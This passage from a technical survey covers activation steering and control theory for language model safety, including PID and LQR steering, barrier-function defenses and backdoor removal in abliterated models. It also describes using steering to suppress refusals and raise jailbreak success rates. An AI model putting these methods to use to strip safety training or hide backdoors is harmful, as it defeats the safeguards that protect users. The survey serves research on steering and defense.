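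If a steering vector has a cosine of $-0.3$ with the refusal direction, a push of length 10 lowers the component along refusal by 3, even if the developer only wanted to change the model's tone. In the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, this cosine explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors in their effect on attack success, but it explained almost none in the 3-billion-parameter model. The largest models were the most sensitive to overlap.

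Li and colleagues then removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector. In the larger models, this reduced the side effect by only 15 to 25 per cent on average, far less than expected if overlap with this direction were the only cause. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the missing component from the rest of the vector. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction therefore helps predict whether it is dangerous, but removing the overlap repairs only a small part of the damage. A developer who adds a vector for style needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

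Vectors that overlap positively with refusal have the opposite drawback. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered attack success but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. A developer who measured only attack success would have counted this vector as a safety improvement.

### Trying to switch off a backdoor

Steering performs worst where the developer cannot observe the behaviour in advance. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, like the hidden security flaw in the previous section's example. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the refusal direction, because that person could have inserted a backdoor at the same time. The model-sharing site Hugging Face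 has more than 9,000 abliterated models, mostly uploaded by individuals.

Anthropic had earlier shown that simple probes, built from a few questions unrelated to the trigger, can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues took their first steering direction from such a probe, built from six of these questions. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, so a direction may predict a behaviour without controlling it. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

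A direction built from the trigger worked better, but in practice the user of a downloaded model does not know the trigger, and finding it is hard. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, tested several methods and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice answer depends on the scores of a few letters at one token, and the order of those scores may not change even under strong steering. A written answer can go wrong at any of hundreds of tokens. If steering had a 0.5 per cent chance of derailing the text at each token, independently of the others, it would derail only 0.5 per cent of one-token answers but 78 per cent of 300-token answers. A steered model can therefore keep its score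 on a knowledge test but be unable to write a usable paragraph.

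## Feedback control: correcting the measured error at each layer

Researchers have adapted two standard tools of control engineering to make each push depend on how far an activation is from its target. PID steering combines the current error with its history and its rate of change. Activation-LQR uses a linear model of each layer to plan the pushes. Both methods control one pass through the layers, so their guarantees cover the computation of a single token.

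### Steering vectors as proportional control

Let $e$ be the error, meaning the target minus the measured value. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

In a car's cruise control, the proportional term opens the throttle further the more the car falls below the set speed. On a long hill this leaves the car slightly too slow, because the extra throttle lasts only as long as there is an error. The integral term keeps opening the throttle until the error is gone, and the derivative term reduces the throttle when the speed is already rising quickly.

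*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, by Nguyen and colleagues, treats layers as time steps. The error at layer $k$ is the difference-of-means vector $r(k)$ between prompts with and without the desired behaviour. Activation addition adds $\alpha r(k)$, so it is proportional control with gain $\alpha$. Nguyen and colleagues also interpret projecting out a direction and the Mean-AcT method as proportional control. Mean-AcT steers one layer, passes the steered activations to the next, and then measures the remaining difference there. Without this sequence, the differences would come from an unsteered model and would not reflect the steering at earlier layers.

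With a linear approximation of each layer, the average error obeys

$$\bar e(k+1) = \bar A(k)\,\big[\bar e(k) - u(k)\big] + w(k),$$

where $\bar A(k)$ is the layer's average Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives. The disturbance $w(k)$ contains the effects of differences between prompts and of the curvature that the approximation leaves out.

Suppose the error is a single number, $\bar A = 1$, the proportional gain is 0.5 and the disturbance is always 0.2. Then $\bar e(k+1) = 0.5\,\bar e(k) + 0.2$. From a starting value of 1, the error falls to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and approaches 0.4. At 0.4, each correction removes 0.2 and the disturbance adds 0.2 back. Raising the gain to 1 halves the remaining error but does not eliminate it.

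### What the integral and derivative terms add

PID steering replaces the integral with the running sum $s(k)$ of the errors at all earlier layers, and the derivative with the change $\Delta r(k)$ in the error since the previous layer:

$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\, s(k) + K_d\, \Delta r(k).$$

In the example, let $K_i = 0.1$. The sum eventually settles at 2, where the integral term contributes $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, which cancels the disturbance and leaves no error. But when the error first reaches zero, the sum is about 2.5, so the controller overcorrects for a while. The error drops to about $-0.09$ after eight layers and then returns to zero.

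The derivative term is supposed to limit this overshoot by weakening the push while the error is falling. Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that the term never increases the first overshoot. Their proof, however, compares controllers with and without the term at the same error and accumulated sum. With the term, the error takes longer to reach zero, and the sum can grow larger in the meantime. In the example, setting $K_d = 0.1$ increases the overshoot from 0.087 to 0.101. In their experiments with a randomly initialised 150-layer model and with Qwen2.5-3B, proportional control levelled off at a non-zero error, adding the integral term removed this error but caused a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term did reduce the overshoot.

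Their stability result concerns input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the initial error dies away and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. Let $\lVert \bar A(k) \rVert \le M$, let $\lVert \bar A(k)(I - K_p) \rVert \le q < 1$, and let $h$ be the size of the integral gain. They state that the loop with proportional and integral terms is stable if

$$q + Mh < 1,$$

and that a sufficiently small derivative gain preserves this. The integral term then cancels any constant disturbance that lies in a direction the pushes can reach.

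The example satisfies the condition, since $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$. But the published proof contains a sign error, and the condition is not sufficient. If each layer reverses the error, so that $\bar A = -1$, the same gains still give 0.6, but the error eventually grows by about 6 per cent per layer because the integral term acts in the wrong direction. The result holds if $\bar A$ is a constant positive number. Nguyen and colleagues observed that layers tend to preserve the direction of the error, so this failure may be rare in practice. Still, the theorem as stated does not guarantee stability for a real model, whose Jacobians are matrices that change from layer to layer.

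### Measured effects of PID steering

Nguyen and colleagues measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that models may continue offensively. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Mean-AcT, all layers measured unsteered | 1.12 | 1.78 |
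| Mean-AcT, layers measured in sequence | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PID steering, layers measured in sequence | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Measuring the layers in sequence helped more than adding the integral and derivative terms. Those terms prevented about two toxic continuations per 1,000 on Gemma and about five on Llama, but the ranges over the ten runs overlap. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 per cent on Llama.

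They also used PID steering to break safety training, by pushing models away from refusing harmful requests from AdvBench. Compared with a plain difference of means, it raised the attack success rate from 93.3 to 94.9 per cent on Llama3.1-8B and from 90.4 to 92.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B. The test set has only about 100 prompts, so these gains amount to two or three extra harmful answers. The rate rose much more, from 11.9 to 34.8 per cent, on a version of Gemma2-9B trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply. A better controller can therefore also help anyone with access to a model's activations attack it more effectively.

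### Whether errors computed in advance count as feedback

Nguyen and colleagues call PID steering closed-loop, while Skifstad and colleagues regard it as effectively open-loop because it computes its signals offline. They disagree partly about which stage the term describes. When PID steering computes its vectors in sequence, each new vector depends on the effects of the earlier ones, so calibration has a feedback loop. But the errors in that loop are averages over training prompts, and once the model is in use, the controller adds the same vectors in every conversation.

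This is like recording how thermostats ran the boilers in a sample of houses, then running boilers in other houses on the average schedule. Feedback produced the schedule, but an unusually cold house would get no more heat than a warm one. Likewise, if the average gap between a model's activations and the target is 2, a controller that always adds 2 overshoots by 1.5 when the actual gap is 0.5 and falls 3 short when it is 5.

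This matters most for the integral term. Engineers value it because it corrects for unforeseen disturbances, but PID steering corrects only for the average disturbance in its training data. Skifstad and colleagues are therefore right about the deployed controller, at least when it adds its vectors. If a developer instead uses the computed direction to project out a component, the size of the change does depend on the current activation.

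### Activation-LQR step by step

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which dates from around 1960, keeps a linear system near a target while limiting the size of its corrections. Skifstad and colleagues adapted it to language models in an ICML 2026 paper. Their controller adjusts the activation at the last token position at every layer.

The first step is to linearise the layers. Skifstad and colleagues run a set of prompts with the desired property through the model and average the activations at each layer, which gives a typical trajectory $\bar z_k$. They then compute each layer's Jacobian $A_k$ at $\bar z_k$. A small deviation $\delta z_k$ from the trajectory approximately follows

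$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\, \delta z_k + u_k.$$

Next comes the target. The difference-of-means vector at layer $k$ has length $\mu_k$ and unit direction $v_k$. The strength of the feature is $v_k^\top z_k$, and its target is

$$\beta_k^* = \lambda \mu_k,$$

with the same $\lambda$ at every layer. Since the target scales with $\mu_k$, it adapts to the different sizes of activations at different layers. But it starts from zero and not from the average of either set of prompts, which makes $\lambda$ hard to interpret. If the feature strength averages 3 for desirable prompts and 1 for undesirable ones, $\mu_k = 2$, and $\lambda = 1.5$ places the target at the desirable average. If the averages are 10 and 8, $\mu_k$ is still 2, but the same placement requires $\lambda = 5$. Skifstad and colleagues did find that the effect of a given $\lambda$ varied between concepts.

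The third step computes the gains. LQR minimises a total cost over the $L$ layers,

$$J = \delta z_L^\top Q_L\, \delta z_L + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \left( \delta z_k^\top Q_k\, \delta z_k + u_k^\top R_k\, u_k \right),$$

where the matrices $Q_k$ set the price of deviations and $R_k$ the price of pushes. The Riccati recursion solves this problem backwards, starting from $S_L = Q_L$:

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1} (A_k - K_k).$$

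The matrix $S_k$ gives the penalty that a deviation at layer $k$ will cause from that layer to the end of the forward pass. Each gain $K_k$ therefore accounts for how later layers will change the push.

Finally, at every token the controller measures the feature and applies

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\, K_k v_k.$$

A single layer with a one-dimensional activation shows how the penalty weights affect the gain. Let $a = 2$, so that the layer doubles any deviation, and let $q$ and $r$ be the weights on the squared final deviation and the squared push. The gain is $qa/(q+r)$. With $q = r = 1$, it equals 1. A shortfall of 1 would grow to 2 without a push, and a push of 1 reduces it to 1, for a total penalty of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. Doing nothing would give a penalty of 4, and so would removing the whole shortfall. If $r$ falls to 0.1, the gain rises to about 1.82 and a shortfall of only about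 0.18 remains. If the layer instead halves deviations ($a = 0.5$, $q = r = 1$), the gain is 0.25, because less correction is needed.

The vector $K_k v_k$ does not depend on the activation, so the deployed controller adds a fixed direction at each layer, with a strength that depends linearly on one measurement. This is proportional control, with a direction and gain chosen by optimisation. The controller keeps no record of past errors, so a constant disturbance can leave a lasting error, as in the earlier example. It also corrects in both directions, so if a reply is already further from toxicity than the target, the controller pushes it back towards toxicity. A safe set, the subject of the next section, avoids this by requiring a correction only near its boundary.

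Skifstad and colleagues store the full matrices $K_k$, which adds about 2 GB to the 9.6 GB of memory their 8-billion-parameter Llama model uses. Generation with Llama-3-8B slowed from 47 to 34 tokens per second. For a single concept, the simple form would give the same control with far less memory and computation, because only the vectors $v_k$ and $K_k v_k$ need to be stored.

### How similar a layer's Jacobians are

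Computing new Jacobians for every prompt would be too slow, so activation-LQR calculates its gains once and reuses them. This works only if a layer responds to small changes in roughly the same way across the activations it is likely to receive. Hewitt's evidence against linearity is about whether a larger multiple of a vector produces more of the same behaviour, which is a separate question.

To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. They used singular value decomposition to split each Jacobian into pairs of input and output directions, each with a factor by which the matrix stretches it. A few strongly stretched directions dominated every Jacobian. They scored the similarity of two Jacobians from 0 to 1 by comparing their dominant output directions, weighted by the stretching factors, and used random matrices as a baseline for chance similarity.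 For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle ones. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed similar patterns. Similarity was weaker but still present when one prompt contained code and the other was in Japanese or was a jailbreak attempt.

The score compares the output directions of two Jacobians but ignores which inputs produce them. Two matrices can therefore score 1 even if they produce the same output direction in response to completely different inputs. Layers with such Jacobians would respond differently to the same intervention, so one set of gains would not suit both. This makes the score weaker evidence than it looks, particularly for the middle layers, where many steering methods intervene. The tracking experiments are a more direct test because they measure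 how much error accumulates when a controller reuses gains from another prompt.

### The tracking-error bound

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the steered activation and the planned trajectory. Let $\hat\Phi_{k,j} = (A_{k-1} - K_{k-1}) \cdots (A_j - K_j)$, which describes how the controlled layers carry a deviation from layer $j$ to layer $k$. Then

$$\lVert \delta z_k \rVert \le \lVert \hat\Phi_{k,1} \rVert\, \lVert \delta z_1 \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \lVert \hat\Phi_{k,i+1} \rVert \left( \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert + \frac{L_i}{2} \lVert \delta z_i \rVert^2 \right).$$

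The term $\varepsilon_i$ appears because an average of many runs is not a run the model would produce. The constant $L_i$ bounds the layer's curvature. The proof assumes that the layers are smooth and that this bound holds near the trajectory.

The bound is useful only for small deviations. Suppose each controlled layer halves a deviation, $\varepsilon_i$ has length 0.1 and $L_i = 1$. A deviation of size $d$ at one layer then becomes at most $0.5d + 0.1 + 0.5d^2$ at the next. If $d$ starts below about 0.72, the bound settles at about 0.28. If $d$ starts higher, the bound grows with each layer and soon becomes too large to be useful.

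The theorem also assumes that the controller corrects the whole deviation, with $u_k = -K_k\, \delta z_k$, whereas activation-LQR corrects only the part along $v_k$. If $A_k$ doubles every deviation and $K_k$ is 1.82 times the identity matrix, the theorem's controller shrinks all deviations to 18 per cent of their size, while the deployed one shrinks only those along $v_k$ and lets the others double. A corollary extends the bound to the strength of the feature, but it assumes that the planned trajectory already has the target strength $\beta_k^*$. The average trajectory from the first step has that strength only if $\lambda$ happens to match it.

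In ten runs of the theorem's controller on Gemma-2-2B, the measured error stayed within the bound at every layer. The researchers estimated $L_i$ from the largest curvature they observed, so the curvature on an unusual prompt could exceed their estimate. The bound became looser with adversarial prompts and prompts in another language, but tracking remained stable.

### Toxicity, truthfulness and refusal

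To test their target as a feedback signal, Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that uses the error measured at runtime. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations in their tests on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Controller | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| PID steering with averaged errors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
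| PID with measured errors | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Measuring the error made little difference on Gemma and Llama, where averages from training were apparently good enough. On Qwen, PID steering with measured errors cut toxicity by four-fifths, while the version with averaged errors did not reduce it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the two versions also use different targets.

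Activation-LQR gave the lowest toxicity in all three models, and MMLU scores hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, it cut toxicity from 5.64 to 1.12 per cent, a smaller relative reduction. Steering sometimes made the text worse. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity as measured by another language model rose from 9.0 to 22.4, meaning the steered text was much less predictable.

Activation-LQR's advantage over PID with measured errors comes partly from how far a developer can raise the target before the text becomes incoherent. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B with highly toxic prompts and $\lambda = 1$, PID reduced toxicity from 39.7 to 2.7 per cent, while activation-LQR reduced it only to 13.2 per cent. PID's text was incoherent at $\lambda = 2$, whereas activation-LQR still produced varied text at $\lambda = 2.5$, with 1.3 per cent toxicity. At similar levels of word variety,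 activation-LQR outperforms PID on this model, but its lead is much smaller than PID's lead when both use the same $\lambda$.

Truthfulness improved substantially, but other abilities declined somewhat. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 46.2 to 63.6 on Llama-3-8B and from 55.3 to 84.7 on Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4 per cent. The steering directions came from true and false answers in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the version used for testing, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

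Skifstad and colleagues also used the controller to suppress refusal, testing it on five models with 104 harmful requests. It eliminated explicit refusals in all five, but the models did not always comply. Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to only 14 per cent of the requests and neither refused nor helped with the rest. Its rate of harmful answers rose to 77 per cent when the controller steered every token position instead of only the last.

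### From a tracked feature to safe text

The Gemma result shows that controlling a feature does not necessarily control behaviour. The controller removed refusals, but the feature it tracked did not determine whether the model would help. A defence could have the same problem, because a bound on $|v_k^\top z_k - \beta_k^*|$ limits only one number in an activation that may have 4,096, and harmful content can depend on the rest. To guarantee anything about the text, a developer would also have to prove that harmful tokens are unlikely whenever the feature is close to its target. Skifstad and colleagues measure this connection in experiments but do not prove it.

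The theorem also does not bound how errors build up over a reply, although the controller measures the activations for each new token and can correct them. The embedding of each sampled token enters the first layer, so the initial deviation $\delta z_1$ in the bound is new each time. The layers' behaviour changes too, because attention now covers a longer text and uses keys and values that earlier steering altered.

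Skifstad and colleagues suggest that a planner could treat sampling as a disturbance. This would be hard to fit into a theory of small deviations, since one sampled word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Their toxicity and truthfulness tests limited sampling to the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of about 30 per cent, so results may be worse under settings that allow more variety. Feedback across tokens, as in the controller by Eshraghi and colleagues, addresses the longer timescale over which tokens are sampled, but it needs its own analysis.

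### Video models and a reduced state

Text-to-video models avoid the problem of sampling one word at a time. They start with random noise and remove it over several steps, each a pass through all the layers. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) joins these passes into one trajectory so that its LQR controller can plan over the whole generation.

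The difficulty is the size of the state. For a 41-frame video, one activation in the model Wan 2.1-14B has about 88 million entries, and a single full Jacobian would take more than 30 petabytes. Hong and colleagues therefore record the differences between activations for paired prompts with and without an unwanted concept, and keep only the 64 directions that account for most of the variation. If $P_s$ projects the activation at step $s$ onto these directions, the reduced Jacobian is

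$$\tilde A_s = P_{s+1} A_s P_s^\top,$$

a matrix of 64 by 64 entries that they can compute without ever forming $A_s$. The controller measures the feature in this small space and, in the main experiments, acts by adding a vector to the embeddings of the text prompt. Any part of the concept outside the 64 directions is invisible to the controller, and their error bound includes a separate term for it.

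On Wan, the controller reduced the average share of videos with prohibited content across five categories from 36.9 to 14.6 per cent, while the best alternative reduced it to 26.1 per cent. Pornography fell from 50 to 9.5 per cent, but copyright and trademark violations remained at 37 per cent. The controller also changed the content of the videos more than the other methods did. Hong and colleagues recommend combining it with prompt filtering or output moderation.

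## Barrier functions: keeping activations inside a safe set

A barrier function, unlike a controller that tracks a target, restricts the model only near the edge of a safe set. Engineers first used control barrier functions for adaptive cruise control, according to *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026). A car with this system holds the speed its driver chose until it gets too close to the car in front. Most versions for language models have a proof of safety, but the proofs apply to idealised models or learned safety scores.

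### The barrier condition

Let $b(h)$ be a differentiable safety score for the activation $h$, and let the safe set contain all activations with $b(h) \ge 0$. Suppose the activation moves according to $\dot h = f(h) + g(h)\,u$, where $f$ is the drift and $u$ the control. The barrier condition is

$$\dot b \ge -\alpha b, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is allowed to fall at a rate of up to 1 when $b = 2$, up to 0.1 when $b = 0.2$, and not at all when $b = 0$.

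To see why this keeps the activation safe, multiply $b$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} b\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot b + \alpha b\right) \ge 0.$$

The product $e^{\alpha t}\, b(t)$ never decreases, so $b(t) \ge e^{-\alpha t}\, b(0)$. A score that starts at or above zero therefore never becomes negative. If the score starts below zero, the violation shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a score of $-1$ rises to at least $-0.37$ after two units of time.

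The function $b$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in question, some allowed input satisfies the condition. When inputs are limited, a designer may first have to shrink the safe set to a controlled invariant set, because a cart still on the safe side of the boundary may already be moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

### The smallest correction

Suppose the model would move the activation by $u_0$, and the controller can replace this with any motion $u$, so that $\dot h = u$. To disturb the model as little as possible, the controller solves

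$$\min_u \lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b^\top u + \alpha b \ge 0.$$

The permitted motions form a half-space. If $u_0$ lies inside it, the controller changes nothing. Otherwise the nearest permitted motion lies on the boundary, in the direction of $\nabla b$ from $u_0$. Substituting $u = u_0 + \lambda \nabla b$ into the constraint, with equality, gives $\lambda$, and the two cases combine into

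$$u^* = u_0 + \frac{\max\left(0,\; -\nabla b^\top u_0 - \alpha b\right)}{\lVert \nabla b \rVert^2}\, \nabla b.$$

For example, let the score be the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, $b = h_1 = 0.2$, with planned step $u_0 = (-0.5,\, 0.3)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The planned step would take the score to $-0.3$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the first coordinate of the step must be at least $-0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.1$. The correction therefore adds 0.4 to the first coordinate, giving $(-0.1,\, 0.3)$. This step lowers the score to 0.1 and leaves the planned change in the second coordinate intact. If the first coordinate of every later planned step is also $-0.5$, the score halves at each step and never reaches zero.

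### Flat boundaries: LiSeCo and SaP

The simplest safe set is a half-space. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, used one at every layer in a method called LiSeCo. A linear probe at each layer estimates the probability of toxicity as $1/(1 + e^{w^\top h})$, and an activation counts as safe if this is at most $p$. Rearranging gives

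$$b(h) = w^\top h - \log\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) \ge 0.$$

LiSeCo moves any unsafe activation to the nearest point of this half-space. With $p = 0.1$, $w^\top h$ must be at least $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. If $w$ has length 2 and $w^\top h = 1$, the probe estimates a toxicity of 27 per cent. A push of length 0.6 along $w$ lowers the estimate to 10 per cent.

This is the barrier correction with $\alpha = 1$. Because $b$ is linear, the condition $\nabla b^\top u + b \ge 0$ holds exactly when the next state is safe. The guarantee doesn't require a model of how the layers behave, because LiSeCo corrects each layer's output after the layer has computed it. Cheng and colleagues would have preferred to minimise the total size of the pushes over all layers, but that problem has no closed-form solution, so LiSeCo corrects each layer separately and may push more than necessary overall.

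LiSeCo's guarantee applies only to the probe's score. On Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the probes averaged 86 to 90 per cent accuracy on held-out comments, and with LiSeCo on, their scores stayed below $p$. But the share of continuations that a separate classifier labelled toxic exceeded $p$ on Llama and Pythia. It stayed within the bound only on Mistral, where the probes' scores correlated best with the classifier's (0.38, compared with 0.20 on Llama and a statistically insignificant 0.06 on Pythia). These tests used only 25 to 37 prompts per model. Lowering $p$ did reduce toxicity. LiSeCo added 8 to 17 per cent to the time per token.

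SaP, short for Safety Polytope, combines several flat boundaries. Chen, As and Krause (2025) introduced it in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. In the notation of a later paper, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a learned feature extractor turns the activation into $z = g(h)$, and the safe set is

$$S = \{z : \varphi_k^\top z \le \xi_k \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K\}.$$

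Training pushes each unsafe example past at least one facet by a margin and keeps safe examples inside all the facets by the same margin. An additional training term encourages even use of the facets, and interpretability tools can link individual facets to recognisable kinds of harm. Because a polytope is convex, every point between two safe points also counts as safe. If harmful features lie between two groups of harmless ones, no polytope can include both harmless groups and exclude the harmful features.

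SaP uses gradient descent to search for a nearby safe activation. In the version tested in *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the search penalises violations but does not forbid them, so it can end at a point that is still unsafe.

### Controlling only the first token

LiSeCo and SaP change the same activation that they score. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, asked whether a controller could keep the last token's activation safe by changing only the first token's. They treat depth as continuous time, include both attention and feed-forward steps, and represent the normalisation in each layer by having activations move on an ellipsoid. A toxicity classifier scores the last token's activation, and $b$ is a threshold $\gamma$ minus that score. The controller may change the first token's activation freely throughout the pass.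 Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, apply a barrier to the choice of tokens instead of changing activations.

Moving the first token changes what the last token's attention reads, which immediately changes the rate at which the last token moves but not its position. The control therefore first appears in $\ddot b$. The number of times $b$ must be differentiated before the control appears is its relative degree, which is two here, as it is for the position of the cart on a rail.

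The ordinary barrier condition constrains $\dot b$, which the controller cannot set directly. A second-order barrier adds an intermediate function and imposes a barrier condition on that instead:

$$r = \dot b + \alpha b, \qquad \dot r \ge -\alpha_1 r.$$

If $r$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. Since $r \ge 0$ is the original barrier condition, $b$ also stays non-negative if it starts non-negative.

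To keep the cart to the left of position 1, set $b = 1 - x_1$ and $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 1$. Then $r = 1 - x_1 - x_2$, and the condition on the motor is

$$u \le 1 - x_1 - 2x_2.$$

At position 0.4 and velocity 0.5, $r$ is 0.1 and the cart must brake at a rate of at least 0.4. At position 0.9 with the same velocity, $r$ is $-0.4$, so the method gives no guarantee. At position $-9$ and velocity 9.9, $r$ is again 0.1, but the cart must now brake at a rate of at least 9.8. A motor limited to $|u| \le 1$ could not brake that hard, and the cart would overshoot.

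Silvestre and colleagues prove that their $b$ is a second-order barrier function if two conditions hold. The first, surjectivity, is that changes to the first token can push the last token's velocity in every direction. The second, nondegeneracy, is that the classifier's gradient is nonzero on the boundary of the safe set and everywhere outside it, because where the gradient is zero, small movements don't change the score to first order. They also prove that, at any given state and depth, surjectivity holds for almost every choice of attention matrices.

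Despite that result, a trained model can have states where surjectivity fails, as Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. Similarly, for a fixed $x$, $x - \theta$ is nonzero for almost every $\theta$, yet for every $\theta$ there is an $x$ at which it is zero. Even where surjectivity holds, the influence may be weak. Every term in its formula contains the attention weight that the last token gives to the first. If those weights fall to a hundredth of their value, the controller needs roughly 100 times as much input for the same effect.

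Silvestre and colleagues report no experiments and leave the design of an actual controller to later work.

### How BarrierSteer learns and combines its barriers

BarrierSteer replaces flat boundaries with neural networks and acts once per token, on the layer-20 activation $h$. By default it uses four networks, each computing one score $b_k(h)$. An activation is safe if all the scores are at least zero.

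Tran and colleagues train the networks on activations from replies that a classifier has labelled safe or unsafe, with every token inheriting its reply's label. Writing $[x]_+$ for $\max(0, x)$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h \in \text{safe}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[-b_k(h)\right]_+ + \lambda_{\text{unsafe}} \sum_{h \in \text{unsafe}} \left[\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\right]_+.$$

A safe activation with scores of 0.3 and $-0.1$ adds 0.1 to the loss, because every negative score is penalised. An unsafe activation adds nothing if at least one score is at or below $-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and its scores are 0.4 and $-0.05$, it adds 0.05 times $\lambda_{\text{unsafe}}$. The loss trains the networks to classify activations and has no term for how activations change from one token to the next.

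To handle several constraints with one correction, BarrierSteer merges the scores into a smooth approximation of their minimum:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}.$$

$B$ is never greater than the lowest score, so $B \ge 0$ implies that every constraint holds. A large $\kappa$ brings $B$ close to the lowest score. With scores of 0.2 and 0.5, $B$ is 0.195 at $\kappa = 10$. At $\kappa = 1$ it is $-0.35$, so the state is unsafe under the merged barrier even though it satisfies both constraints.

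### The modelling choice and Theorem 1

The correction at token $t$ starts from the change in the hidden state, $u_0 = h_t - h_{t-1}$. BarrierSteer finds $u^*$, the vector nearest to $u_0$ that satisfies $\nabla B(h_t)^\top u + \alpha B(h_t) \ge 0$, and replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u^*$. This treats the dynamics as $\dot h = u$, with no drift term, so the control is the whole motion. The relative degree is then one, and a suitable $u$ exists wherever the gradient of $B$ is not zero.

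The equation $\dot h = u$ describes a single edit reasonably well, because the controller can overwrite the layer-20 activation with any vector. But it leaves out how the model computes the next activation from the sampled token and the cache. That computation can lower the score sharply from one token to the next, and the controller can react only after the drop.

Another difference from the textbook filter is that BarrierSteer's published algorithm intervenes only if a score is already negative. In the earlier example, the score was 0.2 at the previous token and would fall to $-0.3$ without intervention. The textbook filter limits the fall and ends at 0.1. BarrierSteer evaluates the condition at $-0.3$, which requires an increase of at least $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ from the previous token, so it ends at 0.35. If the score were instead falling from 0.2 to 0.05, the textbook filter would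 stop it at 0.1, but BarrierSteer would do nothing. BarrierSteer therefore lacks the gradual slowing near the boundary that the barrier condition is meant to provide.

By Theorem 1, the corrected motion satisfies the barrier condition for $B$. Under the local model, an activation inside the merged safe set therefore stays there, and for an activation outside it, the violation shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous size. The first guarantee matters little to the algorithm, since an activation with $B \ge 0$ has no negative scores and receives no correction. The second is relevant, but with $\alpha = 0.01$ it guarantees a reduction of only about 1 per cent. In practice the correction can reduce the violation far more, because it also cancels the harmful part of the model's own motion.

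Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case safety guarantee. Finite training data cannot cover every possible activation, and an activation that the networks score as safe can still lead to unsafe text. They add that one correction may not bring the activation into the safe set.

### Results on four models

The main tests used 80 harmful behaviours that were absent from training, and nine published attack methods that had appeared in training with other behaviours. A tenth, adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, appeared only in testing. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

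| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless XSTest questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
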